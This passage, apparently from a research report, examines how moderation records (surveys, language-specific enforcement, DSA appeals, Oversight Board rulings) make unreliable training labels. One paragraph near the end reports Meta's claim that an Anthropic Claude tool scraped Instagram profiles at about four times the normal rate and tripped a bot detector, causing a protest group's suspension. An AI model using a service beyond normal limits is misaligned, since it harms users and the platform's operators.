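Low support for removing a post is weak evidence that people find it acceptable. Most participants correctly identified the intolerant posts as intolerant, and some may have wanted to leave them up because they value free speech or would rather people answered them. A community can have a strong norm against saying something and still not want a company to delete it.

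Support for moderation is much higher for more extreme speech. Some of the same researchers later surveyed 13,475 people in ten countries about a post based on an example of hate speech from X's guidelines. The post called its target "filthy animals" and said they should be punished. Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues (2026) report in *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* that about 72% of participants wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend the account, and only 7% wanted it to do nothing. X's written policy and majority opinion therefore agreed on this post.

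In the United States, 56% wanted removal or suspension, compared with 82% in France. When the post attacked someone because of their gender, the American figure fell to 48%. A platform that removed the post everywhere would create the same label in every country despite these differences in support.

People within a country also differ in predictable ways. Theocharis and colleagues asked participants how important free speech is relative to the harm it might cause. In the United States and Sweden, people near the harm-prevention end of the scale were 30 percentage points more likely to want removal or suspension than those near the free-speech end. The gap was smallest in Slovakia, at 11 points. Left-right political position mattered in most countries but made no clear difference in Slovakia or South Africa. A single label for the post, even one decided by majority vote, would not show this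 disagreement.

Studies disagree about whether people protect their own side. Pradel and colleagues found little sign that they do, since Democrats wanted somewhat more moderation than Republicans even when the victim was a Republican. But a 2025 study by Munzert and colleagues, discussed by Theocharis and colleagues, found that Americans were more tolerant of hateful speech from their own ideological camp and more protective when that camp was the target.

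Support for action is higher still when a whole community keeps breaking the rules. *Bans vs. Warning Labels* (Jhaver, 2024) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,023 US adults about online communities that frequently feature hate speech, violent content or sexually explicit content. For each type, about 90% wanted the platform to either ban the community or put a warning in front of it. That figure combines two different measures, since a warning leaves every post available. In their written answers, participants often called bans too coarse and wanted penalties to fit the severity and type of offence.

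This is another reason not to treat a ban as a label on every post in a community, as Dolma's compilers in effect did. People who support a ban may think it is worth losing some harmless posts to stop the harmful ones. Jhaver also found that people were more likely to support both measures if they thought the community had a strong effect on others. Many worried that it would influence children or push people towards extremism. Their support for a ban therefore partly reflects a prediction about what the posts will do, and if that prediction turned out to be wrong, they could change their minds about the ban without changing their values.

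### Missing context and actual behaviour

Most of these surveys show a post without its context. Theocharis and colleagues left out the sender's identity and any replies so that they could compare reactions to the same post fairly across ten countries. But people use those details to recognise a joke, a quotation or a reclaimed insult. The results are therefore most informative about posts that are hateful in almost any setting, and less informative about the ambiguous posts on which moderators and users are most likely to disagree. Koshy and colleagues made the task more realistic by using real comments and showing the post and the comment above, but their participants' answers still had no consequences for anybody.

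People's behaviour can also seem to contradict their answers. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2022), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from randomly chosen users for six weeks. These users spent less time on the platforms, saw less content and fewer advertisements, and moved some of their activity to other social media. Their own posts also became less toxic.

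The researchers also ran a survey experiment, which indicated that toxic content attracts people by making them curious, so their engagement doesn't necessarily mean they like it more than they admit in surveys. Time spent on a post is no better a measure of approval than a survey answer, and a developer who replaced takedown labels with engagement data could mistake curiosity for approval. The research also shows that removing toxic posts can cost a platform money, which gives it a reason to remove fewer than its users would like.

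### Uneven suspensions and shared judgement

Enforcement can affect one group much more than another and still be consistent with a standard that both groups accept. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in Misinformation Sharing Can Lead to Politically Asymmetric Sanctions*, studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users around the 2020 US election. Twitter later suspended supporters of Donald Trump much more often than supporters of Joe Biden. Trump's supporters had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites' quality. A politically neutral policy against misinformation would therefore also have produced uneven suspensions.

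Similarly, Theocharis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, which found that X's community notes label Republicans' posts as misleading more often than Democrats' posts. Users write these notes, so bias among the company's moderators is unlikely to explain the difference.

This is good evidence against inferring bias from unequal suspension rates alone, but weaker evidence that the suspensions were right. Twitter suspended accounts for many reasons, so a user who shared unreliable news may have been suspended for something else. The raters also judged news sites rather than penalties, and people who agree that a site is unreliable may disagree about whether sharing a link to it justifies suspension. To check the suspensions, researchers would need to show a politically mixed panel the posts that led to them and ask about both the content and the penalty.

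## How enforcement differs between languages

A company with one worldwide policy can still label the same remark differently in different languages. Suppose a man in Chicago writes that somebody ought to burn down his rival's shop, and a man in Casablanca writes the same thing in Moroccan Arabic. The policy forbids both posts, but how each is recorded depends on the software that scans it and the people who read it, which vary by language.

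### From one policy to different labels

The platform may first compare each post with a list of banned words. A list catches harmless posts, as Reddit's keyword filters did, and misses threats with a changed letter. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) found that some users deliberately change letters or use emojis instead of words. The study compared four languages for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US civil-rights group.

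Next, a classifier scores the post, if the platform has one for that language. Without one, the threat will probably stay up unless a user reports it. A classifier trained on too few Moroccan examples will miss some threats and flag some harmless posts. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), which draws on interviews with 22 AI experts, describes moderation errors as typically high in Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua because resources are limited.

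Moderation software and reviewers sometimes work from translations. In *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, researchers showed people objectionable and neutral posts in the original Mandarin and in English translation, and asked whether the posts broke Facebook's rules. English speakers judged the harmfulness of the translated posts differently from native Mandarin speakers. The translation may have lost some meaning, or the two groups may have had different standards, but we can't tell which from this comparison.

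A translation can reverse a post's meaning. During Brazil's presidential election in October 2026, President Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Wallace reports that one of the campaign's examples was a post reading "Flávio futuro presidiário!!" ("future prisoner"), which Meta's automatic translation had turned into "Flávio future president!!" The court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally. Meta denied favouring either and blamed technical errors, but the electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors varied by candidate. Wallace doesn't link the mistranslation to any moderation decision. But a reviewer who saw only the English would mistake an insult for an endorsement, and a developer who trained a model on translated posts would pair the moderation label with the wrong meaning.

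If the post needs human review, the platform sends it to a queue for "Arabic", which covers widely different dialects. Elswah and colleagues found that moderators from one country often handle posts from the whole region, including dialects they don't speak. A moderator who doesn't speak Moroccan Arabic might miss the threat from Casablanca or mistake a joke for a threat.

Appeals and audits of removals can catch harmless posts that the platform removed, but not threats that it missed. Moderation in a single language can produce many errors of both types, as in the invented example of community B.

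### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into a conflict in which Hamas fired rockets at Israel and Israel bombed Gaza. The Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, later asked for an independent examination of whether Meta had moderated Arabic and Hebrew content without bias. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), which published *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* in 2022. BSR interviewed Meta staff and affected people, analysed internal data on Arabic and Hebrew cases, and examined individual removals and account restrictions.

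BSR found wrongful removals and missed violations in both languages. Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user than Hebrew content, while violating posts stayed up more often in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. On peak days the number of cases rose as much as tenfold, and Meta had too few reviewers in either language.

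BSR suggested that Meta investigate two possible causes of the wrongful Arabic removals. Arabic posts may not have reached reviewers who understood the dialect, and the classifiers may have made more mistakes on Palestinian Arabic. BSR thought the classifiers were probably less accurate partly because they had learned from human reviewers' decisions, including the mistakes of reviewers who lacked the right language skills or cultural knowledge. If so, classifiers trained on these enforcement records repeated reviewers' misreadings of the dialect on posts that perhaps no person ever read.

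One of the best-known mistakes came from a list of blocked hashtags. A contractor's employee added #AlAqsa to it while copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. Meta then hid the hashtag from search results, although people were widely using it to discuss the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites.

Other differences came from the policy itself. Meta's rules on dangerous organisations draw on US terrorist designations, which focus disproportionately on people and groups that identify as Muslim. Hamas, a designated group, governed Gaza, and the rules made no exception for praising such a group in its role as a government. A Gazan who praised the authorities for repairing a road could therefore break the policy and receive a particularly severe penalty. The label would be correct under Meta's rules but would be very weak evidence of how people in Gaza judge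 such a remark.

BSR acknowledges that its comparison has a major gap because nobody had data on how often posts from Israel and Palestine broke the rules. If Arabic speakers posted more about the conflict, Meta would have made more wrongful removals per Arabic user even if its precision was the same in both languages. BSR also published no error rates, because the internal data did not meet its standard for formal disclosure. BSR has strong evidence that particular mistakes happened and had identifiable causes, but weaker evidence of how much worse Meta treated one language.

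BSR concluded that the bias was unintentional. In a joint statement published by Human Rights Watch (2022), human rights organisations welcomed the review but described Meta's censorship of Palestinians as "constant and deliberate". Whether the bias was deliberate matters a great deal for judging Meta, but a developer gets the same wrong labels either way. Many of those labels may also be permanent, since users who didn't appeal a wrongful removal kept the penalty on their accounts.

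Meta agreed to carry out 10 of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part, and to study six more. It declined the remaining one, which, according to Lawfare, was to fund public research into how counterterrorism law should affect platform policies. In its final update, Meta (2025) counts 16 as fully implemented, including four that it says it was already following before the review. The most relevant change is a system, launched in November 2024, that detects the dialect of an Arabic post and prioritises the post for moderators likely to understand it. Meta expects the system to reduce errors, but the update contains no error rates from before or after the launch.

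Meta dropped a recommendation to track how common hate speech is against particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims, citing limited resources. Without such figures, it is hard to tell whether a rise in removals of antisemitic posts reflects more antisemitism or better detection.

### Four languages with little training data

CDT's comparison covers Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili (Swahili), Tamil and Quechua, a group of Indigenous South American languages. Researchers call these languages "low-resource" because good data for training AI models in them is scarce, although the first three have roughly 80 to 100 million speakers each and Quechua has about 10 million. Over 18 months, Elswah and colleagues interviewed users, content creators, activists, moderators and technology company representatives, held focus groups and roundtables, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users online. Partner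 organisations in Tunisia, Kenya, India and Peru helped find participants and checked the work.

In all four cases, users worried about hate speech and inconsistent moderation. Tamil and Quechua speakers were especially concerned about wrongful removals, and more often thought that companies wanted to silence them. The moderators were often underpaid, and they reviewed disturbing material for long hours with little psychological support. Tired reviewers who don't know a post's dialect probably produce poor labels.

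Some Quechua speakers posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because they had noticed that platforms often left Quechua posts unmoderated. If people move the posts they expect to lose into the language with the weakest enforcement, this selection effect will leave that language with few removals and an unusually large share of unrecorded violations. The low removal rate would then reflect users' success in avoiding moderators, but a developer could misread it as tolerance.

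These studies are good evidence of how moderation works and what users experience, but they can't provide error rates because users often don't know why a post disappeared or whether it broke a rule. A survey of 562 people across several regions also has fairly few respondents per language, and frequent users may encounter moderation more often than others.

Elswah and colleagues also compared how platforms set and apply their rules. Most large companies use one set worldwide. This is simpler and helps them resist government pressure, but it ignores local culture. TikTok adapts some rules to each region, particularly on cultural matters. That may bring removals closer to local norms, but it can hamper users challenging a local norm that violates their rights. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns moderators to content in their native language. Its users seem largely satisfied, though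 the method may not work on a much larger scale.

### Detection and staffing

Platforms rarely release their own classifiers, so researchers usually test public ones. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) took random samples of 20,000 tweets, all posted on a single day in September 2022, for each of eight languages and each of four countries where English dominates Twitter. Three trained annotators followed detailed guidelines to label each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. The researchers scored the classifiers by average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A classifier scores 100% if it ranks every hateful tweet above all the others.

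The best model for each language scored 23.1% on average across five European languages and 9.3% across Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. But English scored only 10.1%, about the same as Arabic, despite having the most labelled data. Across the 12 samples, scores were higher where existing datasets covered the kinds of hate that people posted (a correlation of 0.76), whereas the amount of data made no clear difference. In English, for example, much of the hate was political, and academic datasets contain little political hate. Twelve samples aren't many, but the result suggests that developers can't fix poor performance in a language simply by collecting more of the same kind of labels.

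Performance varied by country as well as language. The best model's average precision was 42.9% on tweets from India and 12.3% on tweets from the United States. Part of this gap may come from the measure, because high average precision is easier to reach when hate is more common. Hate made up 1.7% of the Indian tweets and 0.5% of the American ones.

Poor detection also reduces what human reviewers can find. If moderators read the 10% of tweets that the best model ranked highest, they would catch 70% to 90% of the hate in most samples but only 40% in Turkish. The same effort would produce a much less complete record in Turkish. HateDay's general language models were small and dated from 2024. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) later tested GPT-5.1, which found most of the hate only by wrongly flagging a great many other tweets,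 though newer models may do better.

Platforms could compensate for weak classifiers by hiring more moderators in those languages, but X seems to have done the opposite. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the moderator counts that platforms report under the DSA with the volume of posts in each language. For the same volume of posts, X had 9% as many moderators for Portuguese as for English, and 7% as many for Arabic and for Spanish, according to The Media Leader. Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian, although there were 78 times as many posts in Italian. The Daily Dot found that X's 2023 report listed 81 moderators for German and two for Italian. YouTube, by contrast, had more moderators relative to volume for most of the languages it covered than for English.

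These ratios may exaggerate some gaps. DSA reports cover the EU, while most Spanish and Portuguese posts come from Latin America, where a platform may have moderators it doesn't include in its European count.

TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024 but none dedicated to Maltese or Irish (Kroet, 2024, *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight*). By the first half of 2026, the total had fallen to 3,738, according to the e-commerce blog Shopifreaks (2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*).

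According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the largest platforms must report their moderators' linguistic expertise. The counts are hard to compare. Trujillo and colleagues found that in the first harmonised reports, for the second half of 2025, Meta listed every moderator as proficient in English, although only 4% worked exclusively in it. YouTube listed 6,024 moderators without assigning them to a language, and X reported more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total.

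The same reports should have given the accuracy of automated moderation in each of the EU's 24 official languages. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24, and X covered seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown. Trujillo and colleagues contradict themselves about LinkedIn, saying in one place that it covered 22 languages and in another that it reported by country. Country figures can hide differences between languages, since a system that worked well in French and badly in Arabic could still look accurate in the figures for France. Even a report covering all 24 languages would leave out Arabic, which isn't an official EU language.

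### What happened to hateful tweets

The best available audit found no clear differences in removals between languages, even though differences in detection and staffing should produce them. For the audit, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had native speakers label a larger set of tweets from the same day, this time using Twitter's own hate speech policy, and checked five months later which tweets were gone. The table combines their results with the HateDay detection scores.

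| Language | Best public model's average precision | Hateful tweets removed | Suspended, among users who posted hate | Suspended, among other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 10.2% | 17 of 76 (22%) | 12.0% | 27.3% |
| English | 10.1% | 15 of 58 (26%) | 12.1% | 10.6% |
| French | 37.7% | 36 of 181 (20%) | 9.4% | 3.7% |
| German | 19.3% | 12 of 74 (16%) | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| Indonesian | 11.1% | 9 of 37 (24%) | 16.7% | 5.3% |
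| Portuguese | 14.5% | 3 of 32 (9%) | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| Spanish | 34.1% | 17 of 97 (18%) | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| Turkish | 6.5% | 35 of 151 (23%) | 4.6% | 9.8% |

Removal rates ranged from 9% in Portuguese to 26% in English, but with such small counts, chance could explain much of the spread. After adjusting for other features of the tweets and their authors, the researchers found no significant difference between languages in how much hatefulness affected removal, though with so few hateful tweets they could have detected only a large one. Some users also deleted their own tweets, and the data don't separate these deletions from takedowns.

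The rates may be similar partly because Twitter did little about hate in any language. Hateful tweets were at most slightly more likely to disappear than other tweets, while scams and adult content were far more likely to disappear. Even in Germany, where the law then required platforms to remove illegal hate speech, the rate was no higher than elsewhere.

Twitter suspended about 27% of the sampled Arabic-language users and 2% of the Spanish-language ones, but most of the Arabic suspensions clearly had nothing to do with the hateful tweets in the sample. Arabic-language users who had posted hate were less than half as likely to lose their accounts as those who hadn't, though the exact ratio is uncertain because only nine of the hateful users were suspended. The suspension figures would therefore badly mislead a developer who took them as evidence that Arabic speakers behave far worse or have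 much stricter norms.

The same researchers simulated what would happen if the moderators X reported having reviewed the tweets most likely to be hateful and widely seen. This noticeably reduced users' exposure to hate in English, French and German, but barely reduced it in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Spanish had one of the best detection scores, so the small reduction there was mainly due to a lack of moderators. A platform that started moderating hate seriously without changing its staffing could therefore create large differences between languages that the 2022 data don't show.

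### Separating norms from enforcement

Norms differ between countries, as a survey by Theocharis and colleagues showed, but reviewers applying a single global policy are supposed to ignore these differences. When equivalent posts get different labels under one policy, uneven enforcement is the first explanation to consider, though some reviewers may also be applying local standards.

To separate differences in enforcement from differences in norms, researchers could start as Tonneau and colleagues did, with a random sample of posts in each language, including posts nobody had reported. Native speakers who know the dialect would judge each post against the written policy, and comparing their judgments with the platform's actions would give precision and recall for each language. A larger panel from each community would then say what they think of the post and what they expect others to think,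 since a social norm depends on both. If the panels agreed across languages but the removals didn't, the difference would lie in enforcement, while disagreement between panels about equivalent posts would be evidence of different norms. The 2026 audit completed only the first half of this design, because its annotators applied Twitter's rules rather than giving their own opinions.

The choice of rule also affects how much the rate of hate speech appears to differ between two languages. Under HateDay's definition, which includes hatred of political groups, 1.0% of German tweets and 0.3% of Indonesian tweets were hateful. Under Twitter's policy, the figures were about 0.25% and 0.12%. Political hate made up 66% of the German total in HateDay, which probably explains most of the drop in the German figure.

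Posts in two languages are rarely equivalent, because people discuss different things. Bilingual raters could help by judging both a post and its translation. If the same person finds the Mandarin version harmful and the English version harmless, the translation is the likely cause. The Facebook experiment could not establish this because it compared different groups of readers. Researchers could also study bilingual users who post similar things in Spanish and Quechua. The author's values presumably stay the same across posts, so a large gap in removals would suggest that enforcement differs between the languages, although the posts may also reach different audiences.

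Sudden changes in enforcement offer another test. When Meta began routing Arabic posts by dialect in November 2024, it changed who reviewed them, presumably without any change in users' norms. If removals in Palestinian Arabic then fell sharply compared with a dialect that reviewers already understood well, misreading probably caused the earlier excess. Researchers would need Meta's internal data, and they would have only about two months of it before the company rewrote its hate speech rules in January 2025.

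## What appeals, outside reviews and known errors reveal

A user who appeals a takedown asks for a second judgement on the same post, and the EU now publishes how often it differs from the first. In the DSA's first two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed to them, according to the European Commission. Meta reports that only about 9% of Facebook's removals are wrong. Both figures could be accurate, because people don't appeal at random.

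### Reversal rates at each stage

The platform itself reviews internal appeals. Users can also take a dispute to an out-of-court settlement body, an independent organisation certified under the DSA to review platforms' decisions. Platforms must deal with these bodies in good faith but don't have to follow their rulings. Appeals Centre Europe, a settlement body based in Dublin, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were within its scope, according to its *Transparency Report*.

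| Reviewer and type of case | Cases | Decided for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms, internal appeals | 165 million | 30% |
| Settlement bodies, first half of 2025 | over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |
| Appeals Centre Europe, removed content | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, content left up | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, suspended accounts | under 150 | 35% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, all reviewed cases | 2,907 | 59% |
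| Appeals Centre Europe, default decisions | 7,378 | All, without a review |

The Centre's 59% combines posts that platforms wrongly removed with posts they wrongly left up. About three quarters of the cases the Centre reviewed came from users who wanted somebody else's post removed, so the figure mostly reflects violations that platforms left up and is a poor guide to how many takedowns are wrong.

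The 63% for content left up also depends on who complains. Three civil society organisations, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of these cases and won 68% of them. They search for hate speech that platforms have missed, partly to build datasets for their campaigns. Another group, Vigilia Tech, submitted hundreds of disputes about racist abuse after a football match between Liverpool and Galatasaray, and won all 20 that the Centre had reviewed. People who know the rules and look for clear violations ought to win often. Their wins show that platforms leave up posts that break their own rules, but can't be used to estimate how often platforms make the wrong decision on reported posts.

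### What "overturned" means

When the Centre accepts a dispute, it asks the platform for the content. If nothing arrives within 30 days, it may make a default decision, which is a ruling for the user with no judgement on the content. If the post is still online, the Centre can use the user's link to review it instead. Default decisions made up 72% of all decisions. Counting them as ordinary reversals would raise the Centre's apparent overturn rate from 59% to 88%.

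A developer who used default decisions as labels would get errors in both directions. In about 1,200 cases the platform had removed a post, so a ruling for the user means restoring it, while in about 1,100 others the platform had left a post up, so the same ruling means removing it. The first group would be labelled acceptable and the second labelled violations, although the Centre hadn't reviewed any of the posts.

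Most of the other default decisions concern suspended accounts. Platforms sometimes told the Centre that they couldn't find the content, or sent only the text of the user's profile. Even when a platform cooperates, the Centre asks for only the last post that led to the suspension. The platform may have suspended the account for a year of repeated violations, so the Centre may be reviewing only a small part of the reason. The 35% reversal rate for suspensions could be too low if platforms are more willing to send content when they expect to win.

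Other settlement bodies have the same difficulty. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares the reports of five of them, including User Rights in Berlin, where Eder and Russo work. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, but in 72.1% of those where it reviewed the substance. In disputes over restricted content that the platform should have supplied, User Rights based 66% of its decisions on missing information, and nearly all of those favored the user. The 72.1% figure is therefore the better guide to what reviewers thought of the content, though it still covers only cases that somebody chose to bring.

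In 35.8% of completed cases, the platform gave in before User Rights ruled. A platform might do this because it recognises a mistake or because arguing isn't worth the trouble, and the outcome looks the same either way.

Settlement bodies could have their own biases. According to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*, Appeals Centre Europe started with a grant from the trust behind Meta's Oversight Board and now relies on fees that platforms pay for each case. The grant might make it lenient towards Meta, while the fees give it a reason to keep attracting users. In cases about removed content, it overturned 55% of Facebook's decisions, 49% of TikTok's and 47% of Instagram's, which doesn't suggest that it favours Meta.

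The Centre applies the platform's own policy, including any exceptions the platform makes with reference to human rights. A Czech photographer won a case about a nude photograph because the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. The Centre recommended restoring the photograph for adults only, and Meta did so. The Centre corrects misapplied rules, so its rulings are better evidence of what the policy means than of what users think.

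A ruling may not change the platform's decision either. The Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in the cases from civil society organisations and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. Eder and colleagues report that, at User Rights, what finally happened to the content matched the ruling in nearly 90% of TikTok cases but only about 13% of Meta cases. Many posts that an outside reviewer considered hate speech are therefore still online.

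### How a 9% error rate can produce a 30% reversal rate

Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, 90,000 of them wrongly, so its precision is 91%. People whose posts broke the rules often know it, and spammers may open another account instead of appealing, so suppose also that users appeal 20% of the wrong removals but only 4% of the correct ones. These appeal rates are invented.

- appeals against wrongful removals = 90,000 × 20% = 18,000
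- appeals against correct removals = 910,000 × 4% = 36,400
- share of appeals that are deserved = 18,000 / 54,400 = 33%

More generally, if *e* is the share of removals that are wrong and wrongly removed users are *k* times as likely to appeal as the others, then

share of deserved appeals = *ek* / (*ek* + 1 − *e*).

If *e* is 9%, the share is 9% when everyone is equally likely to appeal (*k* = 1), 33% when *k* = 5 and 52% when *k* = 11. So even the Centre's reversal rate for removed content is compatible with 91% precision if people with good cases are much more likely to bring disputes there, which seems plausible because doing so takes some effort.

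The people who decide appeals make mistakes too. If they reverse 80% of the wrongful removals they see and 5% of the correct ones, the platform reverses 16,220 removals, or about 30% of those appealed. About one in nine of those reversals restores a post that broke the rules. Another 75,600 wrongful removals stand, mostly because nobody appealed them. Precision among the remaining removals is 92.3%, only slightly higher than before. A developer who dropped every reversed decision would exclude only 16% of the wrongful removals.

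The rival explanation is that platforms overestimate their precision. If users whose content was wrongly removed are only twice as likely to appeal as those whose content was rightly removed, and appeals are always decided correctly, a 30% reversal rate implies that about 18% of removals are wrong. If both groups are equally likely to appeal, it implies 30%. Meta's precision figure comes from its own labellers, who may interpret its policies the same way the company does. When outsiders at the Centre applied those policies to disputed Facebook removals, they disagreed with Meta in more than half of the cases.

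Selective appeals probably explain most of the gap. A large share of removals are spam, and few spammers have much reason to appeal the removal of a single post. But that doesn't confirm Meta's figure, because a wide range of error rates fits the same reversal rate. The two figures also cover different things. The 30% includes decisions about accounts and comes from many platforms in the EU, while the 91% is for Facebook worldwide. To choose between the explanations, an outside body would need to recheck a random sample of removals, including those nobody appealed.

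Reversal rates are an equally poor way to compare platforms. If one platform adds a prominent appeal button, more people with hopeless cases may appeal, which would lower its reversal rate even if its moderation is no better or worse.

### Whether deleted comments were legal

Someone who distrusts a platform's rules might judge its removals by the law instead. The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024) covers 1,276,731 comments collected during the summer of 2023 from 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden. Within two weeks, 43,497 of them had disappeared. Legal experts then assessed deleted comments under each country's law.

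| | Facebook comments deleted | Of those, legal | YouTube comments deleted | Of those, legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1.19% | 92.1% | 7.23% | 87.5% |
| Germany | 0.58% | 99.7% | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| Sweden | 0.46% | 94.6% | 4.07% | 94.6% |

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that campaigns for free expression, suggests that removing too much legal content may be a bigger problem than leaving up illegal content. The deleted comments can't show which problem is bigger, because they don't include the illegal comments that stayed up. Since platforms almost always enforce their own terms, most deleted comments would probably be legal even if every deletion were correct. Spam, for example, is usually legal in the sense the researchers used, which left out marketing law.

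The think tank also suggests that platforms in Germany over-removed to avoid fines under the country's Network Enforcement Act. Germany had the highest deletion rate on YouTube, but its rate on Facebook was half of France's, which doesn't fit this explanation well. Differences between the laws also matter. French law has specific offences for defaming the president, members of parliament and the courts, so the same angry comment might be illegal in France and legal in Sweden.

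A more worrying result for a developer is that, on average, over 56% of the deleted comments were general expressions of opinion that attacked nobody, such as support for a controversial candidate. The researchers couldn't tell whether the platform, the page owner or the commenter had deleted them. A commenter may have deleted their own comment over a typo, and a page owner may have deleted one for criticising the page. If a developer labelled these comments "violating", a model might learn that ordinary political opinions are unacceptable.

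### What the Oversight Board has found

The Oversight Board judges Meta's decisions against Meta's policies and international human rights standards. Those standards require a restriction on speech to be based on a clear rule, have a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. The Board can therefore criticise a rule as well as a mistake in applying it.

In 2025, Meta permanently disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers, then asked the Oversight Board whether the ban was right. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), published in June, examines five of the account's posts. Two showed a bullseye over a journalist's face, a third called her a "whore", and a fourth used an anti-gay slur against politicians. The fifth showed a couple apparently having oral sex on public transport and called for their deportation. The Board agreed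 with the ban and with the removal of all five posts.

Meta had removed the slur and the sexual image soon after they appeared, but the death threats stayed up until after the journalist complained to Meta employees she knew. Meta's first review after her complaint removed only the post that called her a "whore", and Meta found the threats only in a second review. A developer who copied the data before the second review would have had "violating" labels for the slur and the sexual image, and might have treated two threats to shoot a journalist as acceptable.

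The case also shows how little can be inferred from a ban alone. Meta can disable an account because violations have accumulated, each adding a "strike", or because one violation is especially dangerous. This account was close to the strike limit, but Meta disabled it mainly because of the threats. The Board found that Meta had no clear framework for deciding which dangers justify an immediate ban, so two reviewers could reach different decisions on the same facts. It also objected that Meta has no penalty between the ordinary strike system and a permanent ban in such cases. Some users may therefore have lost their accounts only because no milder penalty fitted what they did.

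On 2 December 2026, the Oversight Board announced a case in which there were no ordinary posts to label. *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes an Instagram account whose profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organisation, and whose name contained a racial slur. Meta says it would have removed the picture if it had been an ordinary post. Because it was a profile picture, Meta took it to express the purpose of the account and disabled the whole account. The user didn't appeal, so the ban would have stood without review if Meta hadn't referred the case to the Board. The Board has not yet ruled.

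The Oversight Board also finds violations that Meta decided to allow. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Board considered a fake video of a local politician to be hate speech against refugees and overturned Meta's decision to leave it up.

The Board explains its reasoning in detail, which makes its rulings useful examples of how to apply a rule in context. The rulings can't be used to estimate an error rate, because the Board chooses cases that could affect many users, matter to public debate or raise important questions about policy. The Board also has no authority to hear ordinary users' appeals against account bans. But it received more than 750 eligible public comments on the June case, mostly from people who thought Meta had banned them wrongly or didn't know why they had been banned.

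### Five suspensions and restrictions with different causes

On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a coalition that organises protests against President Trump, during a day of demonstrations across the United States. Meta first blamed very frequent posting, sharing or commenting, but the organisers said they had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours, according to *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026). The next day, Meta said that a tool from Anthropic's Claude had been reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate, and that a security system had flagged it as a bot (*Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). If so, the content of the coalition's posts did not cause the suspension.

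Meta apologised and restored the account after about 90 minutes, though the organisers didn't regain full access until 5:33 p.m. The Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the error, and asked why the account wasn't in a programme that guarantees important civic groups a human review first. Legum describes the suspension as one of a series of errors that affected Trump's critics, and reports that Meta didn't answer when asked whether the administration had contacted it about No Kings. The pattern is a good reason to investigate, but establishing bias would also require a comparable list of errors that affected his supporters.

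In Brazil, the Oversight Board said Meta applied its fraud policies too strictly to President Lula's advertising accounts during the election campaign, and thought expert reviewers should have handled the case. Meta blamed technical errors, as it did with the mistranslated post about Lula's opponent. Wallace reports that Meta listed 17 measures in its defence to the electoral court, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on either campaign's advertising accounts. This review would shorten such restrictions but wouldn't necessarily remove a mistaken "fraud" label from training data.

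Hackers caused a third error. According to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on New York Times reporting, Meta deleted Athenia Rodney's accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had seized them. Rodney runs JuneteenthNY, a group whose content she describes as family friendly. She sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the newspaper intervened. If the hackers posted such material, a "violating" label would fit their posts but not the 17 years of work Rodney had put into the group.

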